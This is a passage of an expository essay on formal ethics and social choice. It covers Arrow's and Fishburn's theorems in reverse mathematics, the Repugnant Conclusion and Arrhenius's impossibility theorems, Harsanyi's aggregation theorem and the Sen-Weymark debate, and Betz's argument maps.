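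Fishburn's rules look democratic in one respect, because no finite group can overrule the rest. Eastaugh proves that under any such rule, a coalition that contains all but finitely many voters is decisive. But when the odd-numbered voters disagree with the even-numbered ones, the rule has to adopt one half's preference, and there seems to be no reason to call either half the majority.

Much smaller coalitions can be decisive too. If we sort the numbered voters into a thousand groups by the last three digits of their numbers, one group must be decisive, meaning that it gets its way on every question on which its members agree. Otherwise the complement of each group would be decisive, and so would the overlap of all these complements, which is impossible because that overlap is empty. Sorting by the last six digits gives a decisive group that contains one voter in a million. The title of Kirman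 and Sondermann's paper, *Arrow's theorem, many agents, and invisible dictators* (1972), refers to an idealised voter on whom these ever smaller coalitions converge.

### What the two theorems need

Eastaugh translated both theorems into second-order arithmetic, the language of numbers and sets of numbers. Each voter has a number, and each society has a list of coalitions and a list of profiles, where a profile is one combination of the voters' rankings. Infinitely many voters have uncountably many possible profiles, too many to list, so Eastaugh replaced unrestricted domain with two weaker conditions. First, in every listed profile, the voters who rank one option at least as high as another must form a listed coalition. Second, if we divide the voters into finitely many listed coalitions and assign each a ranking, the resulting profile must be listed. These conditions are enough for the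 proofs above.

RCA₀, the base theory, which guarantees the existence of little more than the computable sets, proves Kirman and Sondermann's result and therefore Arrow's theorem. Because Arrow's theorem is only about finite objects, it can also be stated as a claim about numbers alone, and Eastaugh shows that primitive recursive arithmetic proves this version. Some philosophers identify that system with the reasoning we can do without treating any infinite collection as a completed whole.

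Fishburn's theorem needs a stronger axiom. For countable societies it is equivalent, over RCA₀, to arithmetical comprehension, which the monotone convergence theorem also needs. To prove Fishburn's theorem from this axiom, we go through the list of coalitions in order. We keep each coalition if infinitely many of the remaining voters belong to it, and otherwise keep its complement. Only the voters in the set we kept remain for the next step. The kept sets form a non-principal ultrafilter. "Infinitely many" can be defined by quantifying only over numbers, so arithmetical comprehension guarantees that the set of choices exists.

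The reversal extracts the range of a function from a voting rule. Let f be a function from numbers to numbers that never repeats a value, and suppose we want to know whether 4 is one of its values. Let voter number v prefer X to Y if 4 is among the first v values of f, and Y to X if it is not. If 4 is never a value, every voter prefers Y, so by unanimity society does too. If 4 is a value, all the voters from some point on prefer X, and under any non-dictatorial rule society must prefer X too. So we can tell from society's preference whether 4 is a value. Eastaugh constructs a society whose list contains a profile like this for every number, so a non-dictatorial rule for that society gives the whole range of f. As in the reversal for the monotone convergence theorem, that is enough to prove arithmetical comprehension.

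If f lists the programs that eventually halt, the society is computable but none of its non-dictatorial rules is, because a program that computed one could also decide which programs halt, which is impossible. In other societies, where every listed coalition is finite or leaves out only finitely many voters, a program can carry out the rule that sides with the larger group. In such a society, the rule never has to choose between the odd-numbered and the even-numbered voters.

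Fishburn's original theorem covers every coalition and every profile, and it needs a different kind of assumption. Over ZF, the standard axioms of set theory without the axiom of choice, the theorem is equivalent to the claim that every infinite set has a non-principal ultrafilter. ZF does not prove this claim, which is strictly weaker than the axiom of choice.

Escaping Arrow's theorem by assuming infinitely many voters therefore also requires assuming that certain sets exist. For countable societies the assumption is arithmetical comprehension, which is modest enough that even Sarah, the imaginary predicativist who rejected stronger axioms, accepts it. But the proof shows only that a suitable rule exists, and in general nobody could apply it. The economist Susumu Cato said of another function whose existence depends on the axiom of choice that it "exists, but it is invisible to us". Litak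 (2018), in *Infinite Populations, Choice and Determinacy*, argues that results on infinite populations are justified only if they meet a test, named after the economist Werner Hildenbrand, that requires the infinite case to be relevant to the finite one. Fishburn's theorem does badly on this test, because Arrow's theorem holds for every finite electorate, however large.

Other ways of comparing outcomes for an infinite population may need weaker assumptions. Fatalini and Serafin (2026), in *There can be equitable social welfare orders but no fair voting system*, consider rankings of infinite sequences of well-being levels, one for each person, possibly across many generations. Unlike Arrow, they assume that one person's level is comparable with another's. A sequence must rank higher if it is better for someone and worse for nobody, and swapping levels among finitely many people must not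 change its rank. A non-principal ultrafilter on the natural numbers yields such a ranking. They prove that the converse fails by constructing a model of set theory in which such a ranking exists but no non-dictatorial rule of Arrow's kind exists for countably many voters.

Even these rankings need some part of the axiom of choice, because they give rise to sets of real numbers that have no well-defined length. Some economists would therefore exclude such rankings from economics altogether, while Fatalini and Serafin think the two requirements are appealing enough to justify the extra set theory. Both sides accept the proofs but disagree about whether the requirements justify the assumption.

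### Mathematical assumptions and moral hypotheses

Arrow's theorem is a conditional: if a voting rule for finitely many voters and at least three options meets unrestricted domain, unanimity and independence, then it has a dictator. RCA₀ proves this whole conditional, with the moral conditions as hypotheses, just as "bounded" and "increasing" are hypotheses in the monotone convergence theorem. Eastaugh's result measures which sets must exist for the conditional to be provable. It gives no reason to accept unanimity or independence, and someone who rejects both can accept the theorem and its proof. The axioms used in the proof include no moral premises, so a reader who wants to know which moral claims to judge has to look at the theorem's statement.

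Arrow called the conditions "value judgments". None of them is redundant, because if any one is dropped, some voting rule meets the rest.

| Condition dropped | A rule that meets the others |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | Majority rule among an odd number of voters, if the options lie on a common scale, such as cost, and each voter likes options less the further they are from a favourite point |
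| Social rankings without cycles | Majority rule on each pair |
| Unanimity | One fixed ranking, whatever the voters prefer |
| Independence | The Borda count, which gives each option points for its position in each voter's ranking |
| No dictator | Copying one voter's ranking |
| Finitely many voters | A rule of Fishburn's kind |
| At least three options | Majority rule between two options |

Only the row for infinitely many voters requires a set-existence axiom beyond RCA₀. Choosing among the other rows means arguing about the conditions themselves. Independence, for example, requires that society's ranking of Al Gore and George W. Bush in the 2000 US election not depend on where voters ranked Ralph Nader. Gerry Mackie, a critic of the condition, points out that Nader was on the ballot and so was hardly irrelevant. Unanimity seems harder to reject, but Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that unanimity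 and unrestricted domain together conflict with giving each person a private sphere in which their own preferences prevail.

Arrow's theorem also assumes that voters submit only rankings, but this is part of the definition of a rule, so a list of the conditions does not include it. If voters instead grade the options as "good", "acceptable" or "poor", society can rank the options by their median grades. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, with an odd number of voters this method meets all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. In a 2012 interview, Arrow agreed that his theorem did not cover this possibility. Grading avoids the theorem only if voters use the grades in roughly the same way. If one voter's "good" may be another's "acceptable", the grades carry no more information than rankings, and a close relative of Arrow's theorem applies.

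## Can ethics show which premises a conclusion needs?

Moral philosophers can ask whether a premise is sufficient, irredundant or necessary for a conclusion, as logicians do with axioms. They can use the same tools, which are derivations, countermodels and reversals, though a countermodel in ethics is usually a way of ranking outcomes. The best-known argument in population ethics, the study of outcomes in which different numbers of people exist, has a derivation and countermodels but no reversal. The economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem about combining the good of individuals into the good of society has all three.

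### The mere-addition argument

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit considered the claim that for any large population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population would be better even if its members' lives were barely worth living. He called this the Repugnant Conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion*, the main problem of population ethics has been to find an adequate theory of outcomes in which the number of people, their quality of life and their identities may all vary. Parfit's argument for the conclusion he disliked needs only three populations. In this version, a life at 0 is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it, and lives at 0.1 or 0.2 are barely worth living.

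| Population | Members | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 people at 10 | 100 | 10 |
| A+ | The same 10 people at 10, and 990 others at 0.1 | 199 | 0.199 |
| Z | 1,000 people at 0.2 | 200 | 0.2 |

Many people find each of the following claims plausible.

1. Mere addition: adding people whose lives are worth living, without affecting anyone else, does not make an outcome worse.
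2. Equality: of two populations of the same size, one with an equal distribution and a higher total is better than one with an unequal distribution and a lower total.
3. Transitivity: whenever P is at least as good as Q, and Q is at least as good as R, P is also at least as good as R.
4. Z is not better than A.

Mere addition implies that A+ is not worse than A, and equality implies that Z is better than A+. Transitivity then seems to make Z better than A, which contradicts the fourth claim. Spears and Budolfson's *Repugnant conclusions* credits the economist Yew-Kwang Ng with a formal proof of this kind in 1989.

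Any three of the claims are consistent with each other, as four simple rankings show. Each ranking compares every pair of populations, so it satisfies the general principles, not just their consequences for A, A+ and Z.

| Claim given up | A ranking that satisfies the other three | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Z is not better than A | The total view: more total welfare is better | Z, then A+, then A |
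| Mere addition | The average view: higher average welfare is better | A, then Z, then A+ |
| Equality | Rank populations by their best-off life | A and A+ tie, then Z |
| Transitivity | Compare populations of the same size by their totals. Count a population as better than another if it adds only lives worth living to it. Compare all other pairs by their averages. | Z beats A+, A+ beats A, and A beats Z |

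The third ranking is a terrible moral theory, because it ranks one blissful person among a million wretched ones above a million people who are all almost blissful. But a countermodel only has to be possible, and this one shows that mere addition and transitivity do not by themselves imply that Z is better than A.

The derivation also has a gap, because mere addition implies only that A+ is *not worse* than A, while transitivity applies to the relation *at least as good as*. If some outcomes are incomparable, A+ could be neither better than A, nor worse, nor equally good.

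For example, suppose one population is at least as good as another exactly when its total and average welfare are both at least as high. A+ has a higher total than A but a lower average, so the two are incomparable. Z has a higher total and average than A+, so it is better than A+. Z is also incomparable with A, so it is not better than A. This ranking is transitive, and adding a life worth living never makes an outcome worse, because it always raises the total. All four claims are therefore true on this ranking.

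Deriving a contradiction requires a fifth premise, *completeness*, the claim that of any two outcomes at least one is at least as good as the other. All four rankings in the table are complete. So the five claims conflict, and giving up any one of them removes the conflict.

The argument does not need completeness if its fourth claim is the stronger one that A is at least as good as Z. Since Z is better than A+, transitivity then makes A better than A+, which contradicts mere addition. People who find the conclusion repugnant usually think that A is better than Z, so to escape the contradiction by saying that some outcomes are incomparable, they must weaken that view to the claim that neither A nor Z is better.

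Transitivity also has weaker forms. Suppose that "better than" is transitive but "equally good" is not, perhaps because some differences are too small to notice. Then A+ and A could be equally good, Z better than A+, and Z and A equally good. In *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, Parent and Benzmüller (2024) encoded a version of the argument for a proof assistant and found that some weakenings of transitivity remove the conflict and others do not.

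### Why the argument has no reversal

The argument that Z is better than A rests on four premises, namely mere addition, equality, transitivity and completeness. The countermodels show that the conclusion does not follow from any three of them, so none is redundant. The total view satisfies all four, so they are consistent.

A reversal would have to derive one of these premises from the claim that Z is better than A. Neither moral premise can be derived this way, even if we assume transitivity and completeness. Someone could rank populations only by how many people in them have lives worth living. Z is then better than A, by 1,000 to 10, but no better than A+, so equality fails. Someone else could value each life at its welfare minus 0.05. Z is then worth 1,000 × 0.15, or 150, and A is worth 10 × 9.95, or 99.5, so Z is again better. But adding a person at 0.01 makes an outcome worse, although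 that person's life is worth living, so mere addition fails.

Rejecting a premise may not be enough to avoid a conclusion. A philosopher who rejects mere addition blocks one argument for the Repugnant Conclusion, but someone may find another that does not use it. A reversal, like the one for the monotone convergence theorem, would show that every argument for the conclusion needs the premise.

### Arrhenius's theorems

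Gustaf Arrhenius (1999), in *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions*, observed that Parfit's paradox and the similar results that followed it all invoked some version of the mere addition principle. He went on to prove a series of theorems from other conditions. Thomas (2016), in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, gives short proofs of six of them. The proofs treat welfare as a series of levels, each slightly higher than the last, by about as much as someone gains from eating a gram of chocolate.

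The second theorem is closest to Parfit's argument. It has three conditions, and it replaces mere addition with a principle about cases where the existing people also gain.

- Egalitarian Dominance: if everyone in each of two equally large populations has the same welfare, the population with the higher level is better.
- Dominance Addition: if everyone in a population has the same welfare, then raising them all to a higher level and adding people with lives worth living gives an outcome at least as good.
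- Inequality Aversion: if one group is at a high level and another is at a low level, then moving everyone to a given level in between gives an outcome at least as good, provided the low group is large enough.

The proof takes three steps, shown here with the numbers above and a ladder whose steps are 0.1. The first step raises the 10 people in A from 10 to 10.1 and adds 990 people at 0.1, which by Dominance Addition is at least as good as A. The second step moves all 1,000 people to 0.2. By Inequality Aversion, this is at least as good again if 990 is a large enough group. On the total view it is just large enough, because the total is 200 before and after. Other views may require more people, but the proof works however many are required. The third step raises everyone to 0.3, which is better by Egalitarian Dominance. So 1,000 people at 0.3 are better than 10 people at 10.

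A defender of the average view now also has to explain why the first step makes things much worse, even though it improves the life of every existing person and adds only people who are glad to be alive. The view implies this because the average falls from 10 to 0.2.

None of the conditions is redundant, for much the same reasons as before. The average view satisfies all of them except Dominance Addition, and ranking by the best-off life satisfies all of them except Inequality Aversion. The view that all populations are equally good satisfies all of them except Egalitarian Dominance, since the other two require only that one outcome be at least as good as another. The proof therefore needs Egalitarian Dominance, but nobody is likely to escape the conclusion by giving it up, because a countermodel offers a way out only if someone could believe it.

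Thomas uses a stronger version of Dominance Addition than Arrhenius usually does. Arrhenius normally assumes only that the enlarged population is not worse, which gives the weaker conclusion that A is not at least as good as the larger population. As in Parfit's argument, a "not worse" premise supports only a conclusion that allows for incomparability.

The first theorem uses only one condition besides Egalitarian Dominance. Under this condition, which Arrhenius calls Quantity, a slight loss of welfare for everyone can be made up for by having enough people at the lower level. Some larger number of people at welfare 9.9 is at least as good as 10 people at 10, some still larger number at 9.8 is at least as good as that, and 98 such steps lead to the conclusion that a vast population at 0.2 is at least as good as the original 10 people. Each step looks harmless, but people who reject the conclusion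 have to find one that is not.

The sixth theorem, which Arrhenius favours, does without any principle that adding good lives is harmless. Besides Egalitarian Dominance, it has three conditions.

- Non-Elitism: a slight loss to one person can be made up by raising enough worse-off people to that person's new level.
- General Non-Extreme Priority: a slight loss to one person can be made up by raising enough other people from lives barely worth living to excellent ones.
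- Weak Non-Sadism: there is some number of abominable lives, possibly very large, such that adding them is never better than adding lives worth living.

In a theorem published in 2009 and again in 2011, Arrhenius derived from these a conclusion more repugnant than Parfit's. Given some background population, it would be better to add any number of terrible lives together with enough lives barely worth living than to add any number of excellent lives. Thomas found a mistake in the proof. The derivation works only if the background population can depend on how many terrible lives there are and how bad they are, so the conclusion that follows is slightly weaker. Thomas thinks this weaker conclusion is not much less repugnant, but admits that the difference is hard to understand.

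All six theorems also depend on the ladder. Inequality Aversion, Quantity and Non-Elitism are plausible because nobody expects a slight difference in welfare to outweigh any number of other gains. That reasoning requires a finite number of slight steps between an excellent life and one barely worth living. Critics deny that such a sequence exists. They might hold that a life with deep friendship is better than any number of lives without it, and that losing the last friendship is never a slight loss. Without the ladder, rankings of this type can satisfy all of Arrhenius's conditions. Defenders reply that the argument can be rebuilt for choices with uncertain outcomes, which include all choices that affect population.

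### Accepting the conclusion instead

Logic alone doesn't determine which of the conflicting claims to give up. Arrhenius presents each theorem as a proof that certain conditions are incompatible with a further condition that rules out the Repugnant Conclusion or a relative of it. Thomas presents the same theorems as proofs that the other conditions imply such a conclusion. Arrhenius's readers are likely to look for a condition to reject, while Thomas's may accept the conclusion.

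Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, took the second course, describing the Repugnant Conclusion as a theorem that Parfit had proved and then recoiled from. Huemer argued that the intuition against it is among the best candidates for revision, because several distorting factors may influence it and theories that avoid the conclusion have even more counterintuitive consequences. One suspected distortion is that people cannot picture very large numbers. Parfit (2016) answered that people don't need to picture them to understand and believe that *no* number of lives barely worth living would be better than many very good ones.

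Twenty-nine philosophers, economists and demographers, with the economist Stéphane Zuber as first author, published a statement in *Utilitas* in 2021. They agreed that implying the Repugnant Conclusion is not enough to make a theory of population ethics inadequate, and that avoiding the conclusion should no longer be the central goal of research in the field. As a reply to the impossibility theorems, this amounts to dropping the fourth claim as a requirement on theories. Accepting the total view then becomes a way to avoid the impossibility.

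The economist Dean Spears, one of the signatories, explained in *Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is not necessary* (2021) that they agreed for different reasons. Some think the conclusion is true, others are unsure but think it would not matter much, and others think it makes no sense. Readers of his summary objected that the statement was mostly a report of opinion, and that 30 equally distinguished people might be willing to sign the opposite. Spears replied that the statement takes a substantive position on population ethics. Even so, the signatures add nothing to the derivation. They are rather weak evidence about which premises experts accept, because nobody surveyed the field and the signatories chose to sign.

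### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's theorem concerns a fixed population and choices under risk. A *prospect*, such as an equal chance of a banana or a coconut, assigns probabilities to outcomes. The axioms of expected utility theory require a ranking of prospects to be complete and transitive. Mixing the same chance of a third prospect into each of two others must not change which is better (independence), and no outcome may be so good or so bad that any chance of it, however small, outweighs everything else (continuity). If a ranking satisfies these axioms, one can give each outcome a number, its *utility*, so that the better of two prospects is the one with the higher expected utility. A prospect's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the outcome's probability.

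If Ann likes bananas most and coconuts least, for example, we can set her utility for a banana at 1 and for a coconut at 0. If an apple is exactly as good for her as a 60% chance of a banana and a 40% chance of a coconut, its utility is 0.6. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, but given that choice, her ranking of prospects fixes all the other numbers.

Harsanyi assumed that each individual's ranking satisfies the expected utility axioms, and that society's does too. The only link he assumed between them is *Pareto indifference*, the principle that if two prospects are equally good for everyone, they are equally good for society. His theorem is that, given the expected utility axioms, Pareto indifference holds if and only if society's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, plus a constant. Pivato's condensed version, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation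 Theorem*, also starts from Pareto indifference.

Deriving Pareto indifference from the conclusion is the easy direction. Suppose society's utility is a weighted sum of individuals' utilities. Then its expected value for any prospect is the same weighted sum of their expected utilities. If two prospects are equally good for everyone, each individual's expected utility is the same in both, so the weighted sums are equal and society is indifferent.

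For the other direction, *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) gives a proof that uses fruit. Like Ann, Bob likes bananas most and coconuts least, and his utility for a strawberry is, say, 0.5. We want to find society's utility for giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry. Let society's utility be 0 when both get coconuts, w when Ann gets a banana and Bob a coconut, and v when Ann gets a coconut and Bob a banana.

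1. Toss a coin. In one prospect, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts. In the other, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Ann has an equal chance of an apple or a coconut either way, and Bob has an equal chance of a strawberry or a coconut either way.
2. By Pareto indifference, society is indifferent between the two prospects. Since one of the four outcomes has utility 0, the utility of "apple and strawberry" must equal the utility of "apple and coconut" plus the utility of "coconut and strawberry".
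3. For Ann, an apple is as good as a 60% chance of a banana. If Bob gets a coconut in any case, Pareto indifference makes these prospects equally good for society too, so "apple and coconut" has utility 0.6w. By the same reasoning, "coconut and strawberry" has utility 0.5v.
4. The utility of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry is therefore 0.6w + 0.5v.

The sum weights Ann's utility by w and Bob's by v. The argument does not depend on the particular fruit, and it extends to more people.

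This proof assumes that any outcome for Ann can occur together with any outcome for Bob. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that Harsanyi's own proof also depended on this assumption, which he did not state until 1992. A more general proof uses linear algebra to avoid it. If there are finitely many outcomes, a prospect can be written as a list of probabilities, and the difference between two prospects is a list of numbers that add up to zero. Every such list is, up to scale, the difference between some pair of prospects. If we multiply each number in the list by a person's utility for that outcome and add the results, the sum is zero exactly when that person is indifferent between the two prospects. Pareto indifference therefore means that whenever this sum is zero for every individual, it is also zero for society. By a standard theorem, society's list of utilities must then be a weighted sum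 of the individuals' lists plus a constant. Without the assumption, more than one set of weights may fit.

### What the reversal establishes

The base theory here consists of the expected utility axioms for individuals and for society. The equivalence is informative because these axioms neither prove nor refute Pareto indifference. The weighted sums are models in which it holds, but it fails if society judges each outcome by the utility of whoever is worse off and ranks prospects by the expected value of that number. Suppose Ann and Bob each get utility 1 from a banana and 0 from a coconut. One coin toss gives them either a banana each or a coconut each, and another gives one of them a banana and the other a coconut. Each person has an even chance of a banana in both tosses, so each is indifferent between them. But the expected utility of whoever ends up worse off is 0.5 in the first and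 0 in the second, so society prefers the first.

Many people share this preference, because the first coin toss can never leave one person better off than the other. The reversal shows that if they also think society should rank prospects by expected utility, they have to reject every weighted sum of individual utilities. Anyone who accepts a weighted sum must accept that the two coin tosses are equally good. In the mere-addition argument, rejecting a premise left the conclusion open, but here rejecting Pareto indifference means rejecting the conclusion too.

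Small changes in the premise change the conclusion in precise ways. Pareto indifference allows zero or negative weights, so a society could satisfy it while counting Bob's good as bad. Ruling out such weights requires the stronger Pareto principle, on which a prospect is also better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. This principle holds exactly when the weights can all be positive. Equal weights require a further premise, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk obtain them from impartiality, the principle that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being.

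Other work tests the base theory itself. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, drop completeness, so that individuals and society can leave some prospects unranked. Pareto indifference still yields a form of utilitarianism, but a looser one, with a set of weighted sums instead of a single sum. Shared probabilities matter more. Zuber (2015) studied a wide class of decision rules for cases where people do not agree on the probabilities in advance, and found that aggregation was impossible unless the individuals and the decision-maker all maximise expected utility and hold the same beliefs.

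People seldom accept an ethical principle without reservations, so it also matters what follows if the premise is only roughly true. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, loosens the Pareto conditions by a fixed amount and proves that society's utility then differs from some weighted sum of individual utilities by at most half that amount. A reader therefore can't dismiss the theorem just because they think the Pareto principles are slightly wrong.

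A reader who rejects Harsanyi's base theory can dismiss the result. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to applying independence to society. Suppose Ann and Bob both need a treatment that only one of them can have, and it would be equally good for either to get it. Independence implies that tossing a coin for it is as good as giving it to Ann. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives Bob a fair chance. In reverse mathematics, most people who doubt a strong axiom still accept RCA₀, so an equivalence over RCA₀ is useful to them. Harsanyi's base theory, by contrast, contains a claim about fairness that some of the people he hoped to persuade reject.

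### Whether the utilities measure welfare

Harsanyi took the theorem to support utilitarianism, the view that one outcome is better than another if it contains more total well-being. The economist Amartya Sen objected that the theorem concerns sums of *utilities*, and that these numbers need not measure well-being. John Weymark later stated the objection formally. In Fleurbaey and Mongin's (2018) summary, Sen accepted the mathematics but considered the result "primarily a representation theorem", a theorem about how one can write down society's ranking.

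A countermodel makes the objection precise. Suppose that well-being comes in amounts, and that each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. In the first case, Ann and Bob are both at 4. In the second, Ann is at 9 and Bob is at 0. Total well-being is 8 in the first case and 9 in the second, so a utilitarian prefers the second. Total utility is 2 + 2 = 4 in the first case and 3 + 0 = 3 in the second, so a society that adds up utilities prefers the first. All of Harsanyi's premises are true in this example, but utilitarianism is false. The society follows prioritarianism, the view that gains matter more when they go to people who are worse off.

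The argument for utilitarianism thus lacks a premise, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk identify as Bernoulli's Hypothesis, the claim that one prospect is at least as good for a person as another exactly when its expected well-being is at least as high. This claim is false in the example. A coin toss between 9 and 0 gives Ann an expected well-being of 4.5, but 4 for certain is better for her, because the expected square root is 1.5 for the toss and 2 for the certainty. If Bernoulli's Hypothesis is true, utility rises in a straight line with well-being, and utilitarianism follows given impartiality and the rest of the theorem. If utility does not rise in a straight line, utilitarianism is false. The missing premise is therefore both necessary and sufficient, given the other assumptions.

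This second equivalence turns a question about justice into one about prudence. Someone who accepts Harsanyi's premises and impartiality must treat inequality between people as they treat risk within a life. They can be a utilitarian only if they think that an even chance of doubling one's well-being or losing it all is just as good for a person as keeping what they have. The philosopher John Broome, who did much to popularise Harsanyi's work, reportedly finds this implausible at first sight. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, who report his view, suggest an indirect argument for it: the theorem and impartiality require everyone to have the same attitude to risk, and risk neutrality is the symmetrical choice. That argument is much weaker than the theorem, because it shows at most that risk neutrality is the natural candidate.

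Greaves (2017), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, argues instead that the question has no determinate answer. Before economists developed expected utility theory, utilitarians could say that one life was better than another, but they had not fixed what it meant for one improvement to be twice as large as another. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain this with Greaves's example of boxes in a warehouse. Workers can tell which of two boxes is bigger by seeing which fits through the door, but "twice the size" could refer to a box's side, face or volume. If "amount of well-being" was unclear in the same way, Harsanyi was entitled to define it in terms of utilities, and his critics have no independent quantity with which to contradict him.

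On this reply, the lives at 4 and 9 in the example are really at 2 and 3. The society that prefers two lives at 4 then counts as utilitarian, although its ranking has not changed. Prioritarians who described the same ranking in different terms would have to agree that they were already utilitarians.

Sen did not think the amounts were unclear. In an imaginary dialogue he wrote, a character says of numbers that do not come from choices between gambles, "They reflect my views of the welfare levels and gaps". Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, answered a related defence of Harsanyi by Broome and the philosopher Mathias Risse. He granted that they had identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had overlooked, but argued that their proposal fell short as a normative defence.

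The disagreement depends on whether people can compare differences in well-being without thinking about gambles. One test is to ask them which of two changes is the bigger improvement, such as going from the life at 0 to the life at 4 or from the life at 4 to the life at 9. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that if such rankings meet certain conditions, they determine amounts of well-being without any reference to risk. A reader who can make these comparisons with confidence has reason to side with Sen, and needs Bernoulli's Hypothesis as a separate premise before accepting Harsanyi's conclusion. For a reader who cannot, the hypothesis is a definition, and the premises left to judge are Pareto indifference, impartiality and the axioms of expected utility.

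## What does an argument map show when reasons have to be weighed?

A single proof connects the few premises of Harsanyi's theorem to its conclusion. In most moral debates, though, people give many reasons on both sides, some of these reasons depend on each other, and speakers leave part of their reasoning unstated. An *argument map* shows the claims in such a debate as boxes, with lines or arrows for which claims support or attack which others.

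Teachers of logic drew diagrams of this kind in the nineteenth century. In 1913 the American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore published a method for charting trial evidence, so that a lawyer could see how dozens of facts bore on the verdict. Monroe Beardsley's textbook *Practical Logic* (1950) taught students to number the statements in a passage and join them with arrows. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin drew attention to the general rule, or "warrant", that connects a fact to a conclusion and is often left unstated. According to van Gelder's *Using argument mapping to improve critical thinking skills* (2015), mapping had become popular only in the previous decade or two, mainly as a way to teach reasoning.

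### The parts of a map

Suppose Omar has lent Lena a book, and she is deciding whether to give it back. A map of her thinking might contain these claims:

- Main claim: Lena ought to give the book back to Omar.
- Reason A: Lena borrowed the book from Omar. Borrowing something creates a duty to give it back to the lender.
- Reason B: Omar needs the book for an exam tomorrow. Lena ought to help him when it costs her little.
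- Objection C: Lena's sister needs the book for the same exam. Lena ought to put her sister first.
- Objection D, to the step from borrowing to returning: Omar stole the book from a library.

The two claims in reason A work only together. If Lena never borrowed the book, the rule about borrowing does not apply to her, and without the rule, her borrowing it supports nothing. Such claims are called *co-premises*, or linked premises. Reason B is independent of reason A, since it would count even if Lena had found the book on a bus. If a co-premise turns out to be false, the whole reason it belongs to fails, but any independent reasons still count. Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, put claims into the same reason when each must be plausible for either to support the conclusion. The students they taught often confused co-premises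 with separate reasons.

Objections C and D also work differently. Lena's sister gives her a reason on the other side without weakening reason A. The theft breaks the connection between borrowing the book and having to return it, although Lena did borrow it. Philosophers call this an *undercut*. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with someone who sees a wet lawn and infers that it rained. A critic could deny that the lawn is wet, or could accept that it is and undercut the inference by pointing out that the sprinkler ran overnight.

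### Rebuilding arguments as deductions

Gregor Betz's theory of argument maps needs no special treatment for undercuts. In *Evaluating dialectical structures with bayesian methods*, Betz (2008) defines a *dialectical structure* as a set of arguments and the relations of support and attack among them. He assumes that people can make each argument deductively valid by adding the premises its author left out. One argument supports another if its conclusion is one of the other's premises, and attacks it if its conclusion is the negation of one of those premises. On this assumption, the inference from the wet lawn needs the premise "if the lawn is wet, it rained", and the sprinkler is a reason to reject that premise.

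A *position* assigns "true" or "false" to the claims on the map. It is coherent if it never makes all the premises of an argument true and the conclusion false, and never gives a claim and its negation the same value. A reduced version of Lena's map has four claims:

- Borrowed: Lena borrowed this book from Omar.
- Rule: Borrowing this book from Omar creates a duty to give it back to him.
- Duty: Lena has a duty to give the book back to Omar.
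- Theft: Omar stole this book, and borrowing a stolen book from the thief creates no duty to give it back to him.

The map contains two arguments. Borrowed and Rule together imply Duty, and Theft implies that Rule is false. Four claims allow sixteen positions. Eight of them make Borrowed true:

| Rule | Duty | Theft | Coherent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | no, because Theft rules out Rule |
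| true | true | false | yes |
| true | false | true | no, for both reasons |
| true | false | false | no, because Borrowed and Rule imply Duty |
| false | true | true | yes |
| false | true | false | yes |
| false | false | true | yes |
| false | false | false | yes |

Five of these are coherent. If Borrowed is false, the argument for Duty rules out no positions, and only the two that accept both Rule and Theft are incoherent. The other six are coherent, so the map has eleven coherent positions.

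Someone who accepts that Lena borrowed the book but denies that she has a duty to return it must reject Rule. They need not accept Theft, because they may reject Rule for another reason. Someone who accepts both Borrowed and Theft can still think that Lena has a duty to return the book, perhaps because of the exam, but not because she borrowed it.

*On degrees of justification* (Betz 2009) uses such counts to measure how strongly a debate supports a claim. A claim's *degree of justification* is the share of coherent positions on which it is true. With no arguments on the map, Duty would be true on half of them. The argument from borrowing alone raises this to 4/7, or 57%, and adding Theft's attack on Rule lowers it to 6/11, or 55%. One can also count only the positions that agree with what someone already believes. Among those that accept both Borrowed and Theft, Duty is true on half, the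 same share as with no arguments. The theft cancels the support that the borrowing gave to Duty without supporting the opposite claim, as an undercut should.

Betz shows that these shares obey the laws of probability, but they do not measure how likely a claim is to be true. Suppose we drop Theft and add a second argument for Duty with two absurd premises. Duty's share rises from 57% to 64%, because there are now two ways to be committed to it. It falls back to 57% once we reject one of the absurd premises. Betz gives a more modest reason for believing claims with a high degree of justification, which is that doing so makes one's position more robust.

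His 2008 paper treats maps as constraints on degrees of belief. Someone who is 90% sure of Borrowed and 90% sure of Rule must be at least 80% sure of Duty, because the chance that at least one premise is false is at most 20%.

### A map of the climate-engineering debate

*Ethical Aspects of Climate Engineering* (Betz and Cacean 2012), written for the German Federal Ministry of Education and Research, applies the method to a real controversy. It maps the moral arguments for and against researching and using climate engineering, which means large-scale technical intervention to offset climate change, for instance by spraying sulphur particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight or by taking carbon dioxide out of the air. The map has 14 central claims and 106 arguments.

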